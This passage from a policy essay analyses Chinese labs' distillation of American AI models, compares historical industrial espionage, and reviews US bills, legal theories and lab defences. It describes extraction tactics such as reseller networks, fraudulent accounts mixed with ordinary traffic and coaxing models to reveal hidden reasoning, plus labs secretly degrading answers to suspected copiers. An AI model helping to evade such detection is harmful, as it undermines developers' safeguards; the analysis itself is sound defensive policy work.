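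Talent is also only a partial explanation. More than half of the world's top AI researchers did their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and more of them now stay there to work. This helps explain why China can follow at all. But most of those who go to American institutions stay in the United States, where a junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. China's researchers would have to be much better than America's to make up for the large American lead in chips, and Epoch sees no reason to think they are.

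Distillation is Epoch's best candidate for a one-sided benefit, perhaps reducing the computing needed several-fold, but it doesn't explain the whole difference by itself. Suppose distillation saves fourfold, more efficient training saves nearly twofold, and known ideas and good engineering save another twofold. The last two figures are guesses for illustration. Together the three savings multiply to about 15, which is close to the whole difference. Distillation can therefore be the largest single contributor and still account for only about half of the difference, measured in doublings. Because other factors also contribute, subtracting chips from the total can't reveal how much came from copying.

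### Comparing labs that copy more and less

Outsiders can't test how much distillation helped a Chinese model by retraining it with the distilled data left out. CNAS explains that they lack the base model, its training data, and the answers collected for distillation, and that the training could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They can instead compare companies and periods, which is cheaper but gives results that are much harder to interpret.

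Kevin Xu, an investor and writer who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, argued in Interconnected that independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distil because they lack good data, while labs inside large technology groups can draw on their parents' products. One Chinese team told him it had tried local data suppliers and found the quality too poor. Xu thought stopping distillation would set the independents back temporarily and matter less to the others.

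Xu predicted that large groups would have little need to copy, and he noted that Anthropic hadn't caught any of them doing it. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of by far the largest copying campaign. A company can have a lot of customer data and still lack worked solutions to hard programming problems. Xu may be right that large groups would recover faster, but at least one of them evidently wanted Claude's data as well as its own.

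In February Anthropic attributed less than a twentieth as many exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek as to Moonshot, and it didn't accuse Zhipu. Yet the three companies' best models from late 2025 scored almost the same on Epoch's index (DeepSeek 146.5, Moonshot 145.6, Zhipu 144.6). This is some evidence against the idea that the amount taken from Claude decides how good a Chinese model is. But Anthropic sees only its own customers, and the scores' margins of error are wider than the differences between them. CNAS adds that once one Chinese lab has learned from an American model, the others can learn from that lab's open model, so even a company that never used Claude may have benefited.

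ByteDance could provide a cleaner test of whether Chinese labs need distillation. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, has forbidden the company's AI division to distil any model that ByteDance didn't make, according to AI Under Heaven. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost gave another reason, that copying Claude could help ByteDance catch up but would make it hard to get ahead. If ByteDance's models keep pace under the ban, distillation was probably not essential, at least for a company with ByteDance's money and chips. If they fall behind, the ban will be an obvious possible cause. The ban is too recent to show which will happen.

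The results of developers outside China show that access to a teacher, a model whose outputs can be used to train another, isn't sufficient. France's Mistral released Medium 3 in May 2025 with a score of 134.9, below the 139.3 that DeepSeek's R1 had scored in January, even though anyone could train on R1's outputs. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI and Anthropic forbid rivals to train on their models' answers. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues that Western companies have no lawful way to do what Chinese labs allegedly do in secret. Elon Musk's xAI is a better comparison, since it had plenty of chips and Musk has admitted that it trained on OpenAI's outputs. Its Grok 4 took perhaps 100 times as much training computing as the Qwen model that Alibaba released the same month, but scored only about two points higher. Since a teacher and a huge budget together evidently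 don't guarantee a large lead, the skill of Chinese engineers must account for some of their results.

### Before and after access closed

Comparisons over time should help show how much copying matters, because American companies have restricted what outsiders can see. OpenAI hid its first reasoning model's full reasoning from release, and R1 still came within a few points of that model about four months later. Hiding the reasoning evidently didn't prevent fast imitation of the idea, though it may have slowed it.

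Kimi K3 is a second case. The US government had temporarily put export controls on Mythos and Fable, according to Fortune, and analysts didn't expect a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. K3 arrived in July 2026, just over five weeks after Fable 5's release. That left very little time to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them, so most of K3's ability must have come from Moonshot's own work, from older American models, or from both. A lab apparently doesn't need fresh access to the best model to get within four or five months of it.

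This autumn would have been the best test so far of how much Chinese labs depend on copying if their access to chips had not been restricted too. Anthropic says its new defences reduced the amount of data harvested from Claude by 90–99%, and Tom's Hardware reports estimates that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. But the United States also tightened its rules on renting chips abroad, and Zhipu has allegedly delayed its releases for lack of computing power. If the lag does reach nine months, nobody will be able to say how much each restriction contributed. Labs may also still be training on answers they collected over the summer.

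### Would China slow down too?

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said America was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counted. If Chinese labs kept the same pace whatever American labs did, an American pause of six to nine months would erase that lead.

People who think China depends on American progress draw the opposite conclusion. Hindustan Times reports that they compare China to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but can't overtake it. ChinaTalk considers a rule that makes American labs hold back each new model for another six months. Chinese labs would also wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap between the two countries' best models might hardly change. Limits on American labs' computing might also shrink their lead less than one would expect. By the rough arithmetic above, labs that gave up half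 their computing would eventually lose a little over three months of their lead.

A steady lag of around seven months would be expected whether Chinese labs depend on copying American work or are independent competitors that started later and improve at the same rate. American labs have never slowed down for long enough to show which explanation is right.

Suppose American labs stopped improving their models altogether. Chinese labs that are six and a half months behind would catch up in six and a half months if they could keep up their present pace without help. On ChinaTalk's figures, they might take 13 or 14 months if they first had to work out for themselves everything they would otherwise have copied. Dependence on copying would therefore give the United States up to seven extra months, but it wouldn't make a pause safe indefinitely. A lab that has caught up can keep training its models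 by reinforcement learning without a leader to copy, as American labs do now. Zhang's ban suggests that at least one Chinese company is already preparing to do so.

Chinese labs' dependence on American chips is separate from their dependence on copied work, although people often confuse the two. The chips they already have will keep working even if American labs slow down, so chip dependence would slow China too only if the United States also tightened its control of chips. Meanwhile, China would have a strong incentive to make its own chips and build its own supply of training data.

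Epoch expects frontier labs to benefit increasingly from using their best models for AI research, which could widen their lead over Chinese labs even if the difference in computing power stayed the same. An American slowdown that restricted this research would give up that advantage, while Chinese labs could continue their own research with whatever models they had.

If the United States slowed down by two or three months, it would still be ahead on any of these assumptions, and in principle the slowdown would show whether China slowed down too. But current estimates of China's lag can differ by three months for the same model, so a change of that size would be very hard to detect.

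## What did earlier industrial espionage achieve?

We can't observe how Chinese AI would have developed over the past three years without copying. Older cases of industrial espionage are easier to judge because archives have opened and the outcomes are known. In four of the best-studied cases, stolen or copied technology helped the recipient, but by very different amounts, and only the United States went on to overtake the country it had copied.

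### The Stasi's records

East Germany kept unusually good records of what it stole. The foreign branch of the Stasi, its secret police, ran informants in West German companies, many of them mid-ranking engineers. An evaluator logged each item's date, source and some keywords in a database when it arrived. The database, which survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck, lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 1968 to 1989.

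Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used these records to estimate what the spying was worth. They measured total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The keywords let them match 151,627 items to 16 branches of industry. They then tested whether the gap with West Germany narrowed more in the branches that had received more stolen information. In simplified form, the equation in an earlier draft, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), is:

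$$\Delta g_j = \beta\,\frac{S_j}{Y_j} + \gamma\,p_j + \delta\,g_j + \text{industry and year effects}$$

Here *g* is the logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German productivity in industry *j*, and Δ*g* is its change over the next three years. *S* is the number of items received in the previous three years, *Y* is the industry's output in East Germany, and *p* is the difference between the two countries' patenting rates. A negative *β* means that more stolen information was associated with a shrinking gap. In the draft, a one-standard-deviation increase in information reduced the gap by about 7% over three years.

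This pattern could be misleading because the Stasi didn't choose its targets at random. It may, for example, have spied most on industries where it expected West Germany to pull ahead. The two economists therefore looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting, probably mostly because they had retired or lost their jobs. This gave an estimated effect more than twice as large, but too imprecise to rule out the original figure. They also checked 18 other developed economies that hadn't received the stolen material and found no similar effect overall.

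Without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower by the end of the Cold War, according to the published paper. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) describes the same result as productivity about 15% higher with the spying, and values the gain at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The foreign branch's annual operating budget was much smaller, at 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million West German marks, according to its last head.

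East German industry was still far behind. On the draft's figures, it produced about 35% as much as West German industry from the same labour and capital in 1989, and a 13.3% loss would have left it at about 30%. The 13.3% estimate is also less precise than it looks, since the 2017 draft implied a loss of only about 6%.

About two thirds of the items concerned computers and electronics, the Stasi's biggest target. West German firms in this branch were 4.8 times as productive as East German ones in 1972 and 5.2 times as productive in 1989. The draft estimates that the ratio would have reached 6.6 without espionage, so the spying slowed East Germany's decline relative to West Germany in electronics but didn't reverse it.

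Most of the stolen material was probably worthless. Of the items it graded, the Stasi rated only 2.8% "very valuable", and these seem to have produced most of the gain. Espionage also helped most in industries already closest to the West German level. In those furthest behind, the estimated effect was about a twelfth as large and could easily have been zero. East German engineers presumably couldn't do much with a design too far ahead of their own work.

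Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In remarks that OODA Loop reproduced, Meyersson called espionage "a way to keep up", not a strategy for becoming a leader. Patent counts probably exaggerate the damage to research, because a factory that copies a Western process has nothing new to patent, even if its engineers did a lot of work to get it running. But the draft's simulation suggests that, without the spying, extra domestic research would have made up about a quarter of the lost productivity.

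### Copying IBM's System/360

By 1970 East German engineers had acquired and taken apart more than a dozen Western computers, including IBM's System/360, a family of compatible machines introduced in 1964. The Soviet Union made copying the 360 a policy for most of the Eastern bloc. Its planners wanted a single family of computers, called Ryad, and had apparently chosen IBM's design by 1969.

Copying the IBM 360 made sense for the Soviets because it would save development time and because a compatible computer could run the programs written for the 360, which CIA analysts described as the largest collection in the world. But knowing the design didn't enable Soviet factories to build it. CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* reported that the project was at least three years late and that large-scale production was still several years away. The Soviets lacked the technology to mass-produce integrated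 circuits and precise circuit boards, and Western export controls were keeping them from getting it. By the time the first Ryad machines reached customers in the early 1970s, IBM had already announced the 360's successor.

Ryad wasn't a complete failure. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey of the project, judged the machines backward by Western and Japanese standards but of considerable economic and technological importance. According to *The Rise and Fall of the Soviet Computer Industry*, the bloc eventually built more than 15,000 Ryad machines, compared with 355 of the BESM-6, a fast Soviet-designed computer for scientific work.

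Critics of the decision to copy IBM think it condemned Soviet engineers to follow the company permanently. They have a point, since engineers working to match last decade's American computer weren't designing a new one. But a purely Soviet design would have needed the same scarce circuits, and Soviet programmers would have had to write all its software. Copying helps explain why the Soviet Union never led in computing, but poor manufacturing better explains why it was so many years behind.

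### The Soviet atomic bomb

Espionage was much more useful to the Soviet bomb project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, gave the Soviets detailed information about the bomb's design. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, then followed the American approach of working on both a plutonium bomb and a uranium one, according to The New York Review of Books. He wrote to a party official that espionage had provided "very important guidelines for our research."

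The historian David Holloway believes that stolen secrets saved the Soviets months or even years in building the atomic bomb, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years. We can roughly check these estimates against forecasts by people who didn't know about Fuchs's spying. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 assessment that the Soviets would need five years, until 1951. They tested their first bomb in August 1949, which fits a saving of two years, but other forecasts would give a very different answer. In 1948, the physicist Arthur Compton said he wouldn't be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970.

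The spies couldn't supply uranium. The Soviets took ore from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, searched for deposits in Central Asia, and used prisoners to mine them. They also had to build reactors and extract plutonium, which required more than documents.

Kurchatov's physicists were also good enough to design a bomb themselves. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account, says they had a better and lighter design, but that Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief in charge of the project, insisted on an exact copy of the American one because it was known to work. They tested a design of their own in 1951, but it may also have used stolen information, so its date doesn't show how long they would have taken without it.

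Delays in copying also mattered less for the bomb than for computers. An exact copy of a 1945 bomb could still destroy a city in 1949, but by the time Soviet factories could make a copy of a 1964 computer, it was out of date.

### British textile machines in America

Britain passed ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 to keep its industrial technology at home, banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machines. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) describes how Americans obtained the machines anyway, and how little use a machine could be without someone who understood it. In 1783 a spinning mule, then the most advanced machine for making fine yarn, arrived in Philadelphia, but Joseph Hague, who had built the city's first known spinning jenny, couldn't assemble it.

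The Americans needed a person like Samuel Slater, who had risen from apprentice to overseer in an English mill. After reading that Pennsylvania had rewarded another textile mechanic, he memorised the details of Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning frame and sailed for America disguised as a farmer. In December 1790 he started the first permanent American cotton-spinning mill, staffed by nine children. The mechanics he trained helped build many others, and by about 1810 the country had 61 mills, according to the National Park Service's *Lowell, Story of an Industrial City*. Before 1830 about half the managers and machine-makers were British immigrants, according to lecture notes from Clemson University.

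Jeremy found that once a country had people who knew the machines, it could acquire later improvements from documents such as drawings. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills in 1811 and secretly drew their power machinery. Paul Moody, an experienced American mechanic, built copies and improved them. Lowell then put every stage of cloth-making under one roof, when most American mills only spun yarn.

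British experts disagreed about whether foreigners could copy a machine from a drawing. In 1824 the London engineer Henry Maudslay told Parliament that the French could copy British textile machines from the pictures in encyclopaedias. Manufacturers from Manchester and elsewhere replied that a copyist needed a full-sized machine, and that even a model wasn't enough. Jeremy suspects that Maudslay overestimated foreigners because he judged them by his own workshop, which had precision tools they lacked.

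The United States took most of the nineteenth century to overtake Britain as an industrial power, so copied machines can't explain the whole rise. *The Industrial Revolution in the United States* attributes much of it to Americans adapting British technology to their own conditions, and to accidents such as the Embargo Act of 1807, which cut off foreign trade. Congress also taxed imported cloth from 1816, and without such protection an American mill might have gone bankrupt even with a perfect copy of a British loom.

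### How long the secret would have lasted

Stealing a secret helps a firm only to the extent that it gives a head start over learning the same thing legally. A 1985 survey of 100 American firms by the economist Edwin Mansfield measured how quickly information about new technology reaches rivals. Rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Details of how it worked generally leaked within about a year. Firms can get such information by hiring a competitor's staff, talking to its suppliers or taking its products apart.

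By that measure, stealing an ordinary industrial secret on the day of its discovery would gain a company roughly a year. Using the knowledge takes longer. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, which used citations to trace how ideas spread through the American economy, estimated that technology usually takes 4.8 years to pass between firms. Citations and survey answers measure different things, but the gap between the two figures fits the four cases, in which the receivers had much more trouble making things than finding out how they worked.

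Very tight secrecy makes a theft more valuable, because the knowledge would take longer to spread without it. This is one reason the Soviets gained more from Fuchs than a company usually gains from stealing a competitor's plans.

### When copying pays

| Case | Skill at home | Materials and machines | Pace of the field | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East German electronics | Trained engineers, but far behind the West | Western embargo | Very fast | Fell further behind, but more slowly |
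| Ryad | Able computer designers | Few modern circuits | Fast | Useful machines, years late |
| Soviet bomb | First-rate physicists | Uranium, found and mined at great human cost | An old design was good enough | Perhaps two years saved |
| American textiles | Immigrant mechanics and the people they trained | Machines that local workshops learned to build | Slower | Caught up, then led |

The four cases differ in too many ways to show which condition mattered most. The Stasi study is better evidence on skill, because it compares industries within one country and finds that the strongest industries gained most. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) fits that finding, noting that successful Soviet thefts often led to technical dead ends because industry couldn't absorb the stolen technology.

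Skill alone wasn't enough for East Germany to keep up in chips. East Germans were better educated on average than West Germans, and research staff made up a larger share of their workforce, according to *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (2024).

### What carries over to AI

The comparison is weakest for model weights. People in Philadelphia had a complete spinning mule and couldn't use it, but a copied file of weights works as well as the original. A thief would still need chips and engineers who can run a large model, and the main Chinese labs have both. The historical cases therefore understate how quickly a thief could use stolen weights.

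Algorithmic secrets are much more like Lowell's drawings. The recipient's engineers have to put them to use, and for that they need chips, as Kurchatov needed uranium. Chinese labs already have the skilled people that America lacked in 1783, so a few pages of notes could be enough for them. The Stasi evidence suggests that a follower close to the frontier gains most, but a lab that close may soon discover the same method by itself.

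Fewer than 3% of the Stasi's graded items were very valuable, so the size of a theft is a poor guide to what the receiver gained. One good training method could be worth more than the 14,000 pages that Linwei Ding took from Google or the millions of answers collected from Claude.

There is little sign so far that copying has crowded out Chinese research in the way the Stasi study describes, given how much Chinese labs have invented since 2024. The East German state supplied its factories with Western designs, and the factories had few competitors. Chinese AI companies have to outdo one another, which is hard to do by copying the same American model as everyone else. ByteDance has banned distillation, reportedly in part for this reason.

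If AI models keep improving steadily, a stolen one will become outdated as fast as the IBM System/360 computer did, and the thief will have to keep stealing newer ones. But if some future model gives its owner a decisive military advantage, one successful theft could be enough, as it was with the atomic bomb.

Aschenbrenner most feared the theft of a model that can do AI research. Such a theft would also remove the obstacle that protected Britain longest, which was the need for skilled people. The Americans had to wait for a mechanic who could assemble a spinning mule, but a model of this kind could itself provide the expertise needed to use it.

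## What has been done to stop the transfer, and does it work?

The American government has responded to distillation mostly with warnings and proposals. By the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a law against it, and the White House's memorandum and executive order imposed no duties on AI companies. The labs' own defences have probably done more, though only the labs can measure the results.

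| Measure | Status at the start of December 2026 | Effect on theft or copying |
|---|---|---|
| Export control on model weights, January 2025 | Withdrawn in May 2025 | None |
| Zhipu's place on the Entity List, January 2025 | In force | Restricts American exports to one company |
| White House memorandum, 23 April 2026 | In force, for federal agencies only | Warnings and advice for the labs |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026 | In force, voluntary for developers | None directly |
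| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Approved by a House committee, not law | Would name copiers and allow sanctions |
| BLADE Act (S. 5252) | Senate bill, not law | Aimed at foreign distillation |
| AI Cyber Defense Act, 22 October 2026 | In a House committee | Would produce voluntary guidance |
| American AI Security Act, 10 November 2026 | In two House committees | None directly; would require security reviews |
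| House committees' report, 20 November 2026 | Advice | Would mostly restrict the use of Chinese models |

### A control on weights that never took effect

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about 27 times the computing used in DeepSeek V3's final training run, and exempted open-weight models. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule and wouldn't enforce it. The administration objected to the burden on American companies and to the rule's limits on chip sales to friendly countries.

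The rule would have done little against espionage, because someone stealing weights wouldn't apply for a licence, though it might have made companies more careful about weights they kept in foreign data centres. It also wouldn't have affected distillation, because it didn't cover a model's answers.

### What the White House has ordered

In the memorandum of 23 April 2026, the science adviser Michael Kratsios committed the administration to warning American labs about copying campaigns, helping them coordinate, and developing best practices with them. His only promise on penalties was to "explore a range of measures", according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The State Department reportedly sent its cable to diplomats the next day, along with a formal message to Beijing.

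These warnings don't seem to have deterred anyone. Anthropic says Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude took place in May, June and July, the three months after the memorandum.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, addresses cybersecurity rather than the copying of models. Developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Early access might help an agency warn a lab that a model is worth stealing, but it does not make the model harder to copy once it is on sale.

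### The bills

The most developed proposal is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, in the U.S. House of Representatives. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0 in April 2026, according to The Lobby's page on the act (2026).

The bill as introduced defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised querying of a closed American model to train or improve another one. The querying must also get around the owner's access controls, use false credentials, or break terms that specifically forbid training on the model's answers. Officials could infer the purpose from the number of queries, their timing, or coordination among several accounts.

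The Secretary of State would have 180 days to identify the companies responsible and the foreign resellers that supply them with accounts. A group of agencies led by the Commerce Department would then vote on whether to restrict exports to them. The president could also choose whether to freeze their American assets. Just Security defends this discretion because a president can bargain with a threat he can withdraw.

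The bill defines an extraction attack broadly. Breaking the terms of service is enough, so an AI company could change what counts as an attack by editing its terms. The bill also treats any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack as an "entity of concern", wherever they live. Read literally, this includes a French startup or a Canadian graduate student, but not an American company that did the same thing, as Elon Musk has admitted xAI did. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

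The drafters also seem to have confused distillation with theft of the model itself. The bill's opening findings list weights and architectures among the things that extraction attacks acquire, but collecting a model's ordinary answers yields neither. The opening findings of the U.S. Senate's BLADE Act (*Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*) list them too.

H.R. 8283 would require Commerce to report to Congress on the attackers' methods and on the economic and security consequences of successful attacks, which would be useful even if no sanctions followed. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular Chinese lab. Investigators who can demand records and use intelligence might find out, though the bill doesn't explicitly require them to measure how much the copied answers improved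 a model.

The AI Cyber Defense Act is much milder. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define what a distillation attack is, then write voluntary guidance with the industry. NIST would have 180 days to start talking to companies but no deadline for finishing the guidance, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. AI develops so quickly that guidance that takes two years to write could describe attacks nobody uses any more.

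The American AI Security Act would require developers to let the NSA examine a powerful model before release. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would normally have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and would look for abilities that could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The act wouldn't address copying directly, but a longer wait before release would also delay copiers, since they need access to a model to collect its answers.

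The House committees' November report contains 12 recommendations. They include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, Yeni Safak reported. A Homeland Security order already keeps DeepSeek out of federal civilian agencies. Chinese labs could lose some customers because of such bans, but the bans don't restrict access to American models. The recommendations take up about a dozen pages, and the section on that problem, "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction", takes up roughly one, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's table of contents.

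### The defence bill and the November elections

The fastest way for any of this to become law is the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress nearly always passes and to which members attach unrelated measures. Bill Huizenga, the sponsor of H.R. 8283, offered it as an amendment to the House version in June. By mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*).

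The two chambers still had to agree on a final text at the start of December. Lau and colleagues list the BLADE Act and three chip bills among the proposals that members were revising for it in November, but don't mention H.R. 8283. The leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions, which doesn't guarantee that the final text will address distillation.

Congress has little time left to act. Government funding runs out on 11 December, and Senator Tim Kaine expects the defence bill and defence spending to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses and has to be reintroduced.

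Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. This probably matters less for distillation than for other AI issues, since Republicans and Democrats voted together for H.R. 8283 in committee. The new majority has promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration's chip sales, which could push distillation down the agenda. Mandatory reviews may now have a better chance, because their main sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, is a Democrat. But 56 senators are too few to end a filibuster or to override a veto from a president whose own order rejected compulsory licensing.

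### Theft, fraud or breach of contract?

Breach of contract is the easiest claim to prove. Helen Toner, who runs a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, reports in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all concluded that the Chinese companies had broken their terms of service. But the party that accepted the terms may have been a reseller using a false name, and an American lab that won damages would have trouble collecting them in China.

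AI labs have a weak copyright claim against companies that train on their models' answers. American copyright protects only human authorship, so text that a model wrote by itself generally has no protection. OpenAI and Anthropic also give customers whatever rights exist in the answers. Their contracts still forbid using the answers to train a competing model, so a customer who does this is in breach even if they own the answers.

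Trade-secret law is harder to predict. It protects information only if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and the secrecy makes it valuable. A company that sells answers to millions of people can hardly claim that each answer is a secret. But in 2020 a federal appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A lab could argue that millions of answers, taken together, reveal something that no ordinary customer would learn.

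Toner thinks a developer could have a trade-secret claim if distillation lets a competitor recreate its training data. The claim looks stronger for hidden reasoning traces, because the developer tries to keep them secret and a copier has to trick the model into revealing them. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it a "novel question" whether extracted answers qualify as trade secrets.

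The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids unauthorised access to computers, may fit the facts better. The Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021, ruling that someone entitled to open a file doesn't break this law by using the contents for a forbidden purpose. The ruling would help a customer who trained a model on answers from a genuine account, but it would be much less help to one who came back under a false name after Anthropic had banned them. Even with a good legal theory, prosecutors would struggle to bring a defendant in China to an American court.

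The same training run could break only a contract or be part of a federal crime, depending on how the company got the answers it trained on. Many officials call all of it theft, which hides that difference.

### Sanctions don't need a conviction

The uncertainty matters much less for sanctions. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what Americans may export to a company. To list a company, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it acts against American security or foreign policy interests. They don't have to prove that it stole a trade secret. Sanctions under a 2022 law on trade secret theft do depend on that question, which is one reason Just Security would not rely on that law.

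In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation. The administration wants to punish that kind while leaving open models and ordinary distillation alone, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged the administration to act against the Chinese labs.

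Commerce put Zhipu on the list in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military. By Anthropic's count, the company was still using Claude heavily 18 months later, though the listing may have added to its reported shortage of computing power. Zhipu is only one case, and a listing made specifically for distillation might deter companies with more foreign business to lose.

Listed companies can also rent chips abroad or work through companies that aren't on the list. The risk-intelligence firm Kharon found that some had created new subsidiaries within weeks. Commerce wrote a rule extending the restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one, but suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

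Just Security therefore proposes going further in steps. The president would declare a national emergency over the copying, then stop American cloud companies from supplying the listed labs with computing for AI training. Individual executives and resellers could face sanctions at this stage. If the labs kept copying, he would block nearly all their dealings with Americans and threaten foreign cloud companies that served them. This would hurt a lab more than an Entity List entry, but China could retaliate by restricting exports of heavy rare earths, which the United States has little capacity to refine. American companies that have built products on Chinese models would also need to know whether they could keep using them.

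### What the labs do

Regional bans are the simplest defence. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they are based. A ban stops a lab from opening an account in its own name, but it also shuts out Chinese programmers, students and safety researchers who have no connection with copying. Many of them go to the same resellers that the labs use, so their ordinary questions help to disguise the labs' traffic. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and deliberately mixed the labs' traffic with ordinary questions.

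Identity checks make those accounts more expensive. Honest customers lose time and privacy, and those without accepted documents may lose access. How much the checks cost copiers depends on how quickly the company finds their accounts. At the rate Anthropic reported for Alibaba's busiest day, a single account would need about 176,000 days to make 151 million exchanges. At a hypothetical price of $100 for a convincing false identity, Alibaba would spend about $600,000 on identities if each account lasted a month, and about $18 million if each lasted a day. The comparison suggests that catching accounts quickly matters more than making them slightly harder to open.

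Labs try to detect copying by looking for use that doesn't resemble a person's. According to Help Net Security, the American security agencies' September advisory mentions accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. But many honest businesses also run automated jobs all night, and Toner warned the Senate that many of the measures a company might take would also flag legitimate use.

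Because copiers are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more honest customers than copiers. If 3,500 of a service's million accounts belonged to copiers, a detector that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 3,300 copiers and 10,000 honest customers. If the company banned every flagged account, about three in four of the banned accounts would belong to honest customers. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would lower that share to about one in four, but the company would still ban about 1,000 honest customers. Companies can reduce the damage by requiring more evidence before a ban, but that gives copiers more time.

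Hiding reasoning traces limits what a copier can learn, though R1 still followed o1 within months. Hiding the traces also prevents honest customers from seeing where the reasoning went wrong when the model makes a mistake.

Some defences make a model's answers worse for training. The agencies suggest that companies vary the style and reasoning of their answers to suspected copiers, limit how deeply the model reasons, or quietly switch the account to a weaker model. They say companies can secretly alter the answers they give confirmed copiers. They recommend telling safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, because testers could otherwise measure the wrong model.

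A customer flagged by mistake might never find out why the answers had got worse. The harm could also reach people who have never used Claude. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, so a deliberately poor answer meant for Moonshot could have ended up in the software of one of its customers.

The agencies also mention differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's outputs so that they reveal less. They acknowledge that stronger protection can make a model less accurate. On long tasks, even a small loss of accuracy could be serious. Suppose a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes correctly about 61% of the time. If noise lowers the success rate per step to 98%, that falls to about 36%.

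An honest customer would immediately notice the errors that noise causes. A copier who can check answers automatically would discard the wrong ones and ask again, needing about two thirds more attempts for each correct answer. So noise may harm the customer more than the copier in programming and mathematics, where answers are easiest to check. It makes more sense as a penalty for accounts that the lab already has good reason to suspect.

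### Sharing warnings

A copier banned by Anthropic can try OpenAI or Google next. The three companies have exchanged some information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they belong to. They could share internet addresses, payment patterns and the names of resellers, which might help them spot a very large campaign that looks small to each company alone. Cloud companies and other platforms that resell access would need to take part too.

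The companies' lawyers worry about antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information gives the companies some protection, but Toner said that, judging from private conversations, legal departments still advised caution. She wants the Justice Department to clarify what is allowed. The antitrust authorities set a good precedent in 2014, when they published a statement saying that competition law shouldn't block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Similar new guidance would cost little and wouldn't need Congress.

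The main risk for customers is that one company's mistake could get them banned everywhere. If the companies share evidence about an account, each can check it against its own records, which is fairer than a shared blacklist and probably more accurate.

### Can anyone stop it completely?

Full prevention looks impossible while companies sell their best models to the public. A copier doesn't need an account, because it can buy other people's conversations, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. Those conversations may have come from people using the model normally, so a detector would have had no reason to flag them. A reseller or a maker of programming tools may also have stored millions of useful sessions.

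Copied skills can then spread through open-weight models without anyone contacting the American lab again. Just Security cites research arguing that this is already happening. Such spread means that sanctions on a few companies wouldn't contain what they had copied. An American lab could prevent the copying by withholding a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but it would give up most of the income from that model.

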